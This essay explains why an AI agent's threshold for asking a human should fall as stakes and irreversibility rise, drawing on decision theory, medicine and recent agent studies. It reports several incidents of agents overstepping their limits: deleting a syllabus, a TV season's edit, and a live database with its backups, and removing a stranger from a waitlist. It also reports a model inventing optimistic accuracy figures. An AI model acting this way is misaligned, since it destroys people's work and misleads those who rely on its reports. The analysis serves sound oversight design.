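# Why an AI agent's threshold for asking a human should fall as stakes and irreversibility rise

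## What does it mean to say that an agent's threshold for asking should fall?

An AI agent is a software system that takes in information about its surroundings, decides what to do with some degree of independence, and acts toward a goal that a person has given it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, uses roughly this definition and treats autonomy as a matter of how much work the system completes between points of human involvement. Some agents propose each edit and wait, while others take an instruction in the morning and move files, run code, send messages and spend money before reporting back in the afternoon.

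An agent that works alone for hours must repeatedly decide what to do about its next step. It can act (carry out the step), ask (check with a human before taking the step and wait for the answer), or decline (leave the step undone without asking anyone).

Asking a human always takes someone's time, while acting alone does damage only when the agent is wrong. So there should be some level of doubt above which asking is better than acting alone, and that level is the threshold. The claim is that the threshold should be lower when a mistake would do more damage or be harder to undo.

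### A folder in a company's file store

Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy its shared file store, and the agent is about to delete a folder that nobody has opened for two years. An employee could decide whether to delete it by looking inside, which would take about two and a half minutes and cost roughly $2 if they earn $50 an hour. The folder may be worth $20 if it holds a few charts that someone would have to redraw, $2,000 if it holds a week of an analyst's work, or $200,000 if it holds the only copy of the records behind a disputed contract.

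The agent's *doubt*, *p*, is the probability it gives to the action being wrong, which in the example means that the company would want to keep the folder. The *error cost*, or *stakes*, *L*, is the loss if a wrong action goes through, and the *benefit*, *B*, is the gain if a right action goes through. Both *L* and *B* are measured relative to leaving the folder alone, so declining to act has a value of zero. The example assumes that clearing out a dead folder is worth well over $2. If it were worth less than $2, asking would never be worthwhile, and the agent would do better to leave a doubtful folder alone.

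The *cost of asking*, *c*, covers the human time, interruption and delay that come with one question. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that take the initiative, count interruption and the burden of answering as separate costs. That seems right, because an engineer interrupted while working on a hard problem loses more than the minutes spent replying. For such a person, $2 is too low a value for *c*.

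Because the agent does not know whether it is wrong, it has to compare its choices by *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If there is a 10% chance that deleting a $20 folder is a mistake, the expected loss from deleting it is 10% of $20, or $2. Over a hundred such folders, an agent that deletes them all without asking will be wrong about ten of them and destroy $200 worth of files. An agent that asks about every folder will use $200 of people's time, at $2 per question. Both agents make the ninety correct deletions, so if the human always answers correctly and at once, the two policies come out even.

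### Which number falls

That break-even point is the *asking threshold*, *p\**, the level of doubt above which asking is better than acting alone. It is 10% for the $20 folder and 0.1% for the $2,000 folder, because 10% of $20 and 0.1% of $2,000 are both $2. The stakes rose by a factor of a hundred, so the threshold fell by the same factor.

The same policy can be described by its *required confidence*, which is how sure the agent must be to act without asking. Required confidence is one minus the asking threshold, so it rises as the threshold falls, from 90% for the $20 folder to 99.9% for the $2,000 folder. Two engineers who agree on what an agent should do may therefore sound as if they disagree, because one talks of lowering the bar for asking and the other of raising the bar for acting.

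Published rules mostly state their thresholds as levels of confidence. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent refers an action to a human when its probability of success is below a set confidence threshold, with separate triggers for irreversible actions and for spending above a limit. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), Armesto and Kolb require more confidence for more severe actions. The symbol *p\** can also mislead, because Horvitz used it for a probability of being right in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper that compared the same three choices.

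Stating the threshold as doubt rather than confidence makes differences in error rate easier to see. Moving from 90% to 99.9% confidence reduces wrong deletions from one in ten to one in a thousand. On the doubt scale this is a drop from 10% to 0.1%, while on the confidence scale it is a rise of only about ten points.

An agent's threshold for asking can fall without any change in its confidence. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that no one needs a folder. If the folder is worth $20, the expected loss from deleting it is 20 cents, and the agent should delete it. If the folder is worth $2,000, the expected loss is $20, and the agent should ask. The agent has the same information and competence in both cases, but it should tolerate less doubt before asking in the second.

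A low threshold also doesn't mean asking about everything. If an agent has a 0.05% doubt about the $2,000 folder, the expected loss is $1 and the agent should go ahead, even though a mistake would destroy a week of someone's work. However, agents may not be able to estimate doubts that small.

### Degrees of reversibility

*Reversibility* is how likely it is that people can undo an action's effects, and how much time, effort and money that would take. It is distinct from stakes. Permanently deleting a disposable cache file is irreversible but harms nobody, while a wrong setting in a live payment system can hurt thousands of customers in the hour before an engineer switches it back.

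Two recent news stories show how much it matters whether an action can be undone. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that Anthropic's Claude had deleted a University of Chicago professor's current syllabus and a year of lecture notes while doing a small formatting job. The files were restored from Dropbox. The same outlet's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work. The two acts were much alike, but the second seems to have left no usable copy.

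Recoverability is a matter of degree, and it depends partly on whether anyone notices the error, because people can't undo a mistake they haven't seen. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, the agent of Lovable, an app-building service, wrote a login check with its logic inverted, so that it let in the people it should have blocked. The code is easy to change back, but nobody caught the fault before more than 170 applications had gone out with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

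Whether a mistake can be undone or stopped also depends on how much time people have to notice it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contrasts moving a file to a trash folder, where the user can restore it for 30 days, with deleting it permanently. The 30-day window probably doesn't protect a folder that the finance team opens once a year, because it will run out before anyone looks. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its volume-level backups in roughly nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in.

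Repairing an agent's mistake can also destroy later work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, added a later edit of the kind a colleague might make, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's change. In all eight trials, this removed both edits. A more careful method, which merges the versions, kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits touched the same line, that method left the file unchanged and postponed the repair. These were small test files, so the result does not show how often the problem arises in offices. But in general, the longer people keep working after a mistake, the more work they can lose by restoring an earlier version.

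Finally, the loss may fall on someone other than the person who gave the instruction. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was trying out the functions of a booking system when it removed another member from a waitlist and could not put them back. The member had no connection to the agent or its user. In the file store, the folder may belong to another department or to a client, and *L* has to include their loss too.

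Waghmare and Sufi turn these differences into a five-step scale. The right-hand column below applies it to the file store.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example in the file store |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent has changed | Listing the folder's contents |
| Restorable | Writing back a complete saved copy, which the agent's side can do alone and no outsider has seen change | Moving the folder to a trash area from which the agent can restore it |
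| Compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost, to a state the owner accepts as equivalent | Deleting reports that the company can generate again for a known fee |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting a folder that only an administrator can dig out of a backup |
| Irreversible | Nothing suffices | Deleting the only copy, or sending the folder to someone outside the company |

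The last example concerns disclosure, where the existence of an undo command is most misleading. A sender may be able to delete a message, but the people who read it still know what it said. For this reason, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences. Reverting a file on one machine, for example, does not retract a release that has already gone out. An action counts as restorable only if the agent has a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log meets only the first of these conditions, at best.

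A folder's files are worth the same whether an agent moves the folder to the trash or deletes it permanently. But the expected loss from a wrong deletion is lower if the folder is in the trash, because there is a fair chance that someone will notice and recover the files.

### A missing fact and a missing permission

An agent may ask a human for information or for permission. In Pochampally's examples, an agent needs information when it asks which of two files named "final_report" the user means, and permission when it asks whether it may permanently delete a file. It may lack that permission even when it knows everything about the file. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of how models handle such decision points, also lists asking for clarification and requesting approval as separate actions.

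The difference between a missing fact and a missing permission matters to whoever has to fix the agent, because better search tools might find the fact but can't produce a permission that nobody has given. It matters less when calculating the threshold, because the agent's doubt includes both the chance that it has picked the wrong folder and the chance that it has picked the right one but the owner would have said no. If there is a 5% chance that the action is wrong for either reason, and the folder is worth $2,000, the expected loss is $100, compared with $2 for asking.

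Both kinds of question are worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. Tang and colleagues define a question's information value as the expected value of the agent's best decision once it has the answer, minus the value of its best decision now, minus the cost of asking. If no possible answer would alter the agent's beliefs, its authorization or the worth of its options, the first two terms cancel and only the cost is left. An agent that asks about deleting a folder but would delete it whatever the human replied wastes the $2 cost of asking, and probably some goodwill.

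Some actions also require permission regardless of their expected value. If company policy requires the head of finance to approve deletions from the finance archive, an agent that is 99.99% sure of a yes still does not have that approval. Tang and colleagues therefore treat authorization as a limit on which actions the agent may take. No expected benefit can outweigh that limit, though the agent may still ask for the missing approval. The asking threshold applies within the limit, to steps that the instruction leaves to the agent's judgment. "Tidy the file store" leaves many such steps, because it clearly allows some deletions but does not specify which.

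## Why does the threshold for asking fall as the cost of an error rises?

The break-even points for the $20 and $2,000 folders come from a calculation that compares acting, asking and declining. The simplest version assumes that the human answers immediately, approves every correct deletion and stops every wrong one.

### What each choice is worth

An agent that deletes a folder without asking gains *B* if the deletion is right, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, and loses *L* if it is wrong, which has a probability of *p*. An agent that asks makes the same gain on right deletions, because the human approves them, and loses nothing on wrong ones, because the human stops them. It pays *c* in both cases. The expected values are:

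- acting: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*
- asking: (1 − *p*)*B* − *c*
- declining: 0

The first term is the same for acting and asking, so it drops out of the comparison. Asking is better than acting when *pL*, the expected loss from acting, is greater than *c*, the cost of a question. Asking is therefore better when *p* is above the threshold *p\** = *c*/*L*. The benefit doesn't appear in the threshold because a human who never errs never blocks a deletion that would have produced a benefit.

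Asking is also better than leaving the folder alone only when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*B*. Above that limit, the deletion is so likely to be wrong that the small chance of a useful one doesn't justify asking.

If clearing out a dead folder is worth $10 and a question costs $2, the upper limit is 80%. The agent should therefore ask about the $20 folder when its doubt is between 10% and 80%. The table shows one case below that range, one within it, and one above it.

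| Doubt about the $20 folder | Value of acting | Value of asking | Value of declining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8.50 | $7.50 | $0 | Act |
| 20% | $4.00 | $6.00 | $0 | Ask |
| 85% | −$15.50 | −$0.50 | $0 | Decline |

Asking can be the best choice only if *c*/*L* is below 1 − *c*/*B*, which rearranges to *c* < *BL*/(*B* + *L*). For the $20 folder, a question must therefore cost less than $6.67. Suppose the only person who could answer is an engineer whose interruption costs $8. Asking would beat acting only if the agent's doubt were above 40%, and would beat declining only if it were below 20%, so the agent should never ask. It should delete the folder if its doubt is below one third and leave it alone otherwise.

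Higher stakes raise the most an agent should pay to ask a question, but never above *B*, the benefit of the deletion. An agent worried about a valuable folder can always leave it alone and lose only that benefit. For the $200,000 folder, the limit is a fraction of a cent under $10, so paying $12 to ask about the $10 clean-up would waste money.

### Ten times the stakes, a tenth of the doubt

A question costs $2 whatever the folder contains, so the agent may accept an expected loss of up to $2 per folder without asking. If an error would lose ten times as much money, the expected loss reaches $2 at a tenth of the probability of error.

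| Error cost (*L*) | Asking threshold (*c*/*L*) | Required confidence | With nobody to ask, act below this doubt (*B*/(*B* + *L*)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10% | 90% | 33% |
| $2,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| $200,000 | 0.001% | 99.999% | 0.005% |

The value of acting and the value of asking are both straight lines when plotted against doubt. Raising *L* makes the line for acting fall more steeply but doesn't move the line for asking, so the two cross at a lower level of doubt.

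The number of questions can rise more slowly than the threshold falls, depending on how the agent's doubts are spread. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to delete 1,000 folders. Its doubt is 0.05% for 900 of them, 1% for 80 and 30% for the other 20. If a wrong deletion costs $20, the agent should ask about 20 folders. At $2,000 it should ask about 100, and at $200,000 about all 1,000. The number of questions grows by a factor of 50 while the stakes grow by a factor of 10,000.

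The $2,000 case also shows how much risk remains under the rule. The agent deletes 900 folders without asking, at an expected loss of $1 each, or $900 in all. The chance that at least one deletion destroys a week of someone's work is more than one in three. Asking about all 900 would have cost $1,800, so by this calculation the company is better off not asking. A manager who finds that risk unacceptable probably values the lost week at more than $2,000 or doubts the agent's 0.05% estimate.

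### Scale and asymmetry

People who say that an agent should be more careful when the stakes are high may mean that the loss is large compared with the benefit (*asymmetry*) or that everything about the decision is large (*scale*). The two affect the agent differently.

Suppose nobody is available to ask, so the agent can only act or decline. Acting is better when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when the agent's doubt, *p*, is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). This limit depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit. With a benefit of $10 and a loss of $20, the agent should act if its doubt is below one third. The limit is the same for a benefit of $1,000 and a loss of $2,000. If the company cares only about the average result, an agent working alone has no reason to be more hesitant about the larger decision.

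In the morning, when someone can answer for $2, the scale of the decision starts to matter. The agent should ask about the smaller decision when its doubt is between 10% and 80%, and about the larger one when its doubt is between 0.1% and 99.8%. With more at stake, it asks about some deletions it would otherwise have made without checking. It also asks about some it would otherwise have rejected, because even a 1% chance of gaining $1,000 is worth a $2 question.

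In the table of folders, *L* rises while *B* stays at $10, so both effects apply. Asymmetry lowers the last column, and with it the level of doubt at which an agent that can't ask should give up on a deletion. For the $2,000 folder, that level is about 0.5%. An agent with a 1% doubt would therefore leave the folder alone if it couldn't ask, because acting has an expected value of minus $10.10. Asking is worth $7.90 because it allows a useful deletion that the agent would otherwise have skipped.

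If people compare an agent that asks a lot with one that deletes everything, its questions seem like a safety measure that slows the work down. For high-stakes steps, it is often fairer to compare it with an agent that skips the step, since asking lets it finish work that the other agent would leave undone.

### LookOut and the three regions

In 1999, Horvitz drew the three choices as lines on a graph for LookOut, a program built at Microsoft Research. LookOut read each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something or look at the calendar, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

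The graph's horizontal axis is the probability that the user wants the service, so doubt falls from left to right. Each choice has one value if the user wants the service and another if not, and a straight line joins the two. Asking is usually less annoying than opening a calendar on top of the user's work if they don't want an appointment, but usually worse than going ahead if they do. The line for asking therefore starts above the line for acting and ends below it. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting. In the file store these are 1 − *c*/*B* and *c*/*L*.

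Horvitz also described how the threshold for acting rather than doing nothing changes with the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar does more harm, so the program should be surer before opening one. A larger screen reduces the harm, because the calendar covers less of what the user is doing. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act at a lower probability.

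The first of these cases also shows that a rise in *c* can cancel the effect of higher stakes. The harm LookOut could do was mostly interruption, and asking is an interruption too. When the user is concentrating, *L* and *c* both rise, so their ratio may hardly change. An agent that deletes files is different, because the value of a lost folder doesn't depend on how busy the person answering is.

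LookOut's users could either enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz remarked that a threshold set directly still implies a set of values. If a company tells its agent to ask whenever its confidence in a deletion is below 95%, and a question costs $2, the company is treating every wrong deletion as a $40 loss. That is too high for the $20 folder and far too low for the $2,000 one. With a 1% chance of being wrong, the agent would delete the $2,000 folder without asking, risking $20 on average to save $2. Tang and colleagues, who treat Horvitz's analysis as one case of a more general result, similarly note that a fixed threshold on probability alone is guaranteed to be the best rule only if the action's other attributes stay the same.

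### Tests and treatments

Physicians had worked out much the same rule before LookOut. A physician who suspects a disease can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. These choices correspond to an agent's options of declining to act, asking a human, and acting.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer began in 1975 with the case in which no test is available, which corresponds to an agent with nobody to ask. Under their rule, as given in the textbook chapter *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a doctor treats when the probability of disease is above *C*/(*C* + *B*), where *C* is the harm of treating a healthy patient and *B* is the benefit of treating a sick one. If harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%. For a safe and effective treatment, such as antibiotics for pneumonia, it may be under 10%. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write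 the formula as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the harm, which shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm.

In the chapter's medical example of that situation, some patients who may have a blood clot in the lung are allergic to the contrast agent that the definitive test requires. Many physicians say they would start such a patient on blood thinners if the probability of a clot were 5 to 10 percent. The formula implies that they regard the benefit of treating a real clot as 9 to 19 times the harm of treating a patient who has none.

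Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of testing and sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the physician should treat without testing. Only patients between the two should have the test.

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives both thresholds for tests that sometimes miss a disease or find one that isn't there. For a perfect test, they reduce to *c*/*B* and 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of the test, including any harm to the patient. These are probabilities that treatment is right. The corresponding probabilities that treatment is wrong are 1 − *c*/*B* and *c*/*L*, which match the file store's thresholds.

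However, clinicians have not widely adopted the threshold method. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have often looked implausibly far from what physicians do. One explanation they offer is that people apply the method to diseases defined by the outcome the treatment should prevent, so they count the same risk twice, once as a probability and once as a harm.

An agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose it is considering deleting a folder, with a 1% chance that someone needs it and a loss of $2,000 if they do. Someone asks the agent to estimate the stakes, and it reports $20 because it has already multiplied the loss by the 1% chance. A program then computes a threshold of $2/$20, or 10%, and allows the deletion because 1% is below the threshold. The correct threshold is $2/$2,000, or 0.1%, so the agent should have asked. *L* has to be the full loss if the action is wrong,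 with no discount for how unlikely that is.

### What an answer is worth

The same problem arises in pattern recognition, where a machine may reject a pattern instead of classifying it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for such a machine, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of *c*, the machine should reject a pattern whenever the probability of the first class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. This is the file-store rule with *B* and *L* both equal to 1, where choosing the other class replaces declining. The machine should never reject if the loss from a rejection is more than half the loss from an error, which agrees with the limit *BL*/(*B* + *L*).

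The same paper points out that the machine doesn't need an exact probability. If *c* is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability of the first class is 88% or 96%, because both are above 80%. Likewise, an agent only has to determine whether its doubt is above or below the threshold. For the $200,000 folder, where the threshold is one in 100,000, an agent that can't tell whether its doubt is one in 100 or one in 1,000 should still ask, because both are above the threshold.

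All of these rules are instances of the *value of information*, an idea that Ronald Howard set out in 1966. It is the most that a decision maker should give up for an answer before choosing. For the file store, this value depends on what the agent would do without the answer. If its doubt is low, it would delete the folder, and a perfect answer saves it the expected loss *pL*. If its doubt is high, it would leave the folder alone, and a perfect answer gains it (1 − *p*)*B*. The answer is worth the smaller of these two amounts, and the agent should ask if that is more than *c*. The amounts are equal when *p* is *B*/(*B* + *L*), the point at which an agent that couldn't ask would be indifferent between acting and declining. The answer is worth the most at that point, *BL*/(*B* + *L*), so the agent should never ask if *c* is higher than that.

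Even an informative answer has no value if it doesn't change the decision. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of men with the classic symptoms of angina, chest pain that comes on with exertion. About 90% of them have coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises the probability to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at well under 76%, so they would treat the patient after either result. A human reviewer's answers could likewise leave an agent's decision unchanged if they are no more informative than that test.

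### Do language models move their thresholds?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule for agents built on language models in *Act or Escalate?*. Their agent makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a lender will approve a loan, and must then either implement it or escalate the case to a human. They prove that, if the agent's estimates of its own accuracy are correct, it minimizes expected cost by implementing its prediction when the probability of being right is at least 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of escalating and *L* is the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as escalating, this required confidence is 75%.

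They then tested how eight language models behaved. Each case came with a hint giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on cases of that kind, so the models didn't have to judge their own accuracy. When no costs were stated, no threshold was wrong in itself, but the models' thresholds differed widely. One model switched from mostly escalating to mostly implementing at an accuracy of 53%, while two others, by the fitted trend, would have escalated more than half of cases even at 100%. A company that swapped one model for another would therefore have changed its threshold without meaning to.

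DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, that an error was four times as bad as escalating. This raised its share of right choices only slightly, from 62.0% to 63.9%. The share rose to 78.8% when they also let the model reason at length before deciding. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reached 87.1% with the same combination.

Training the Qwen model worked much better. The researchers gave it worked examples that multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. It then made almost every decision correctly, at ratios from 2 to 50 and on a set of film preferences it hadn't seen in training, so the rule itself is easy to learn. But when the researchers removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually an optimistic one, and did the arithmetic correctly on that. Its score fell to about 84%.

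*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) varies the other half of the ratio, the cost of a question. In its simulation, a robot arm has failed at a task and must either attempt a repair or ask a person what went wrong. A wrong repair adds 10 units of cost and a question adds 3, so if the person always answered correctly, the robot should ask once its doubt reached 30%. The simulated person is correct only 80% of the time, which raises the threshold to about 41%. The threshold falls to 18% if a question costs 1 unit and rises to 76% if it costs 6. At 10 units, the robot should never ask.

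None of the six small open models they tested followed these changes. Pixtral-12B asked every time, whatever the cost of asking, and Llama-3.2-11B asked in 19 to 29 percent of cases, too rarely when the cost of asking was low. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs instead of the model's own confidence. Their results show that a model can ask many questions without having a threshold that responds to costs, but the models were far weaker than the best now available, so current agents may not fail in the same way.

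### What the result assumes

The most important of the four assumptions behind the formula *p\** = *c*/*L* is that the cost of asking stays fixed as the stakes rise. In practice, people take longer over bigger decisions. If checking the $200,000 folder takes a lawyer an hour and costs $200, the threshold is 0.1% instead of 0.001%. That is still well below the 10% for the $20 folder, because the cost of asking has risen by a factor of 100 and the stakes by a factor of 10,000. The threshold falls if *c* grows by a smaller factor than *L*, stays the same if both grow by the same factor, and rises if *c* grows by a larger one.

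The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error and answers immediately. Asking can be worth less than the formula implies if the reviewer misses some errors, and so prevents only part of the loss, or if waiting for the answer causes harm.

The agent also has to know *L*, and *L* has to be a single number. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list the assumption that costs are known and fixed among the limitations of their analysis. A folder that nobody has opened for two years could be worth nothing or hold the only copy of a contract, so the average loss depends heavily on how likely the folder is to hold the contract.

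Finally, the calculation treats each question as a separate decision. It ignores that one answer could settle forty similar folders, or that the agent could open the folder and look for the answer itself. It also assumes that the human has time for every question worth asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person, and finds that the question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. It also finds that an agent with other work to do can do better by asking early, since it can keep working until the reply comes.

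## What does irreversibility add to the case for asking?

The formula *p\** = *c*/*L* does not include reversibility, yet most people would want an agent to ask more readily before an irreversible step. Irreversibility can enter the calculation in two ways. It raises the average loss from an error, because people can repair fewer errors. It also removes the chance to decide again after learning something new, whose value economists call *option value*. In simple cases these are the same loss, so an agent that counts both will ask too often.

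### The chance that someone undoes the error

Let *D* be the full damage from an error that nobody repairs, *u* the probability that someone notices the error and undoes it, and *r* the cost of the repair. The error cost is then an average over the two outcomes:

*L* = (1 − *u*)*D* + *ur*

Suppose the agent moves the $2,000 folder to the trash by mistake. There is a 95% chance that someone notices in time and restores it, which takes $10 of staff time. In the other 5% of cases, the mistake costs the full $2,000. *L* is therefore $100 plus $9.50, or $109.50, and with a $2 question the asking threshold is 1.8%. For a permanent deletion, *u* is zero, *L* is $2,000, and the threshold is 0.1%.

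An agent with a 1% doubt should ask before permanently deleting the folder, but it can move the folder to the trash without asking. If clearing out the folder is worth $10 either way, using the trash is worth about $8.80 on average, compared with $7.90 for asking and then deleting, so the agent does best by choosing the reversible option.

| What the agent does | Chance of repair (*u*) | Repair cost (*r*) | Error cost (*L*) | Asking threshold |
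|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the $2,000 folder permanently | 0% | none possible | $2,000 | 0.10% |
| Moves it to the trash | 95% | $10 | $109.50 | 1.8% |
| Deletes it, leaving a backup that only an administrator can restore | 95% | $400 | $480 | 0.42% |
| Moves it to a 30-day trash when people open it once a year | 8% | $10 | $1,840.80 | 0.11% |
| Moves the $200,000 folder to the trash | 95% | $10 | $10,009.50 | 0.02% |

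The 8% is roughly the chance that someone looks for the once-a-year folder within 30 days. The trash helps much more with the $200,000 folder, but the agent should still have a lower threshold for asking before moving that folder to the trash than before permanently deleting the $2,000 one.

Whether people notice a mistake usually matters more than how much it costs to fix. If restoring the $2,000 folder from the trash were free, the threshold would rise only from 1.8% to 2%, but if the share of mistakes that go unrepaired fell from 5% to 2.5%, it would rise to 3.3%. A company that wants fewer questions may therefore gain more from telling owners what the agent has moved than from making restores faster. The repair cost must also include any harm done before the repair.

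*POLAR* (2026), which describes a safety check on agents' tool calls, scores reversibility from 0 to 1 and compares its method with a simpler critic that answers only "reversible" or "irreversible". If cancelling a $100 booking brings back only $80, the score falls by a fifth. An action that is reversible only within some limit, such as a refund period, keeps its score inside the limit and drops to zero outside it. Effects outside the system score zero. The score reflects how much an undo recovers, but it has no separate term for whether anyone will notice the mistake.

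Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a four-class scale much like Waghmare and Sufi's. They class a sent email as "compensable" because the agent can send a correction, but that works only if the recipient reads the correction before acting on the first message. The example shows how easy it is to overlook *u*. They also point out that a better model can't unsend an email or reverse a settled payment, so reducing these losses requires changing the tools, for example by making actions reversible by default. In the formula, that means raising *u* or lowering *r*.

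### Deciding after the facts are in

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the second argument in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar model the same year. In Arrow and Fisher's model, the owner of wild land can develop it now, or leave it alone and choose again in a second period. Development is permanent. The owner doesn't yet know how much the land will be worth developed or wild, but will know by the start of the second period.

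Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, compare an owner who will learn the facts with one who won't. Let *X* be the land's second-period value if developed and *Y* its value if wild. An owner who waits and learns can choose whichever turns out to be larger. On average this is worth E[max(*X*, *Y*)], where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. An owner who waits but learns nothing has to choose whichever is larger on average, which is worth max(E[*X*], E[*Y*]). The difference is the option value:

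E[max(*X*, *Y*)] − max(E[*X*], E[*Y*])

Environmental economists usually call it *quasi-option value*, because they had already used "option value" for a different quantity that depends on people's dislike of risk.

This difference is never negative. The larger of *X* and *Y* is always at least as large as either one, so its average is at least as large as either of their averages. Intuitively, an owner who learns something useless can ignore it. The argument uses only averages, so it holds even for an owner who is indifferent to risk.

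Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the formula with a partly hypothetical case, a mountain area in Mexico where botanists had found a wild perennial relative of corn. They put the average future benefit at $3.111 billion for developing the area and $0.763 billion for preserving it. They also assume a one-in-four chance that preservation will bring some benefit, which could be as much as $6.82 billion if breeders produce a cheaper corn. The chance to find out before deciding is worth $328 million, so the owner should develop at once only if starting now, instead of a period later, gains more than that.

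Research on business investment separately reached a similar idea. In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the right to postpone an investment to a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher set out to prove that the two ideas are the same. He put the land model's benefits into Dixit and Pindyck's formula, which takes the value of the best plan with learning and subtracts the value of the best plan without it. The first-period terms cancelled, leaving the average of the maximum minus the maximum of the averages.

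Those terms cancel only if waiting is the best choice in both plans. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2003) showed that the two values generally differ by the gain or loss from postponement itself, apart from any learning. Fisher conceded in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

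The same paper works through Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to $100 or $300, with equal chance, and stay there. With interest at 10%, building now is worth $600, and waiting to see the price is worth $773. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the difference, $173. The quasi-option value is higher, $227, because it is measured against waiting without learning the price, which is worth $545.

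*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that either value leads to the right decision if the owner uses the decision rule meant for it. Comparing the quasi-option value alone with the project's net value can lead to the wrong decision, because a postponed project may still be worth something even if the owner learns nothing. The dispute mostly disappears when an agent asks a question and the human answers within a minute, because so short a delay does almost no harm and the two values are practically equal.

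### One loss, counted twice

If an action gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 with probability 0.4, acting now has an expected value of 60 minus 40, or 20. An agent that knew the outcome first would act only in the good case, for an expected value of 60. A question that reveals the outcome is therefore worth up to 40. In the option-value formula, 60 is the average of the maximum and 20 is the maximum of the averages.

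Now suppose someone always discovers the error and can undo it for 10. Acting now is worth 60 minus 4, or 56, and asking is worth at most 4.

In both versions, the value of the question is *pL*, the expected loss it avoids. This is 0.4 × 100 = 40 in the first version and 0.4 × 10 = 4 in the second. Irreversibility makes the question ten times as valuable entirely by raising *L*.

A designer who calculates an expected loss of 40 and then adds an option value of 40 has counted the same loss twice, so the agent will value an answer at 80 instead of 40. If asking reduces the payoff by 50, the agent will still ask and end up with 10 on average, when it would have averaged 20 by acting alone.

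In the file store, this mistake halves the threshold for permanently deleting the $2,000 folder, from 0.1% to 0.05%. Suppose there are 1,000 such folders and the agent sees a 0.08% chance that deleting each one is wrong. It would ask about all of them, using $2,000 of people's time to prevent an expected loss of $1,600.

Environmental economists have had to correct the same error. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns against listing option value as one more benefit of preservation. Option value is the gain from deciding in a better way, so someone who has already worked out the best sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate it.

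Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that systems built to maximize expected value commit too early to irreversible actions, because they treat each decision as a single calculation and give option value too little weight. This criticism fits an agent that compares only acting with declining. In the example, that agent compares 20 with 0 and acts. If it can also ask, asking is worth 60 minus the value lost by asking, so the same maximizing agent asks whenever that loss is less than 40. The example therefore gives no reason to abandon expected value, but it shows how much the decision depends on which options the agent considers.

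*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that directs an agent at each step to ask the user, search for information, take a reversible action or commit to an irreversible one. It chooses the option with the highest predicted utility, which is the chance of completing the task minus one penalty for the interaction involved and another for the chance of taking an irreversible action without the required authorization.

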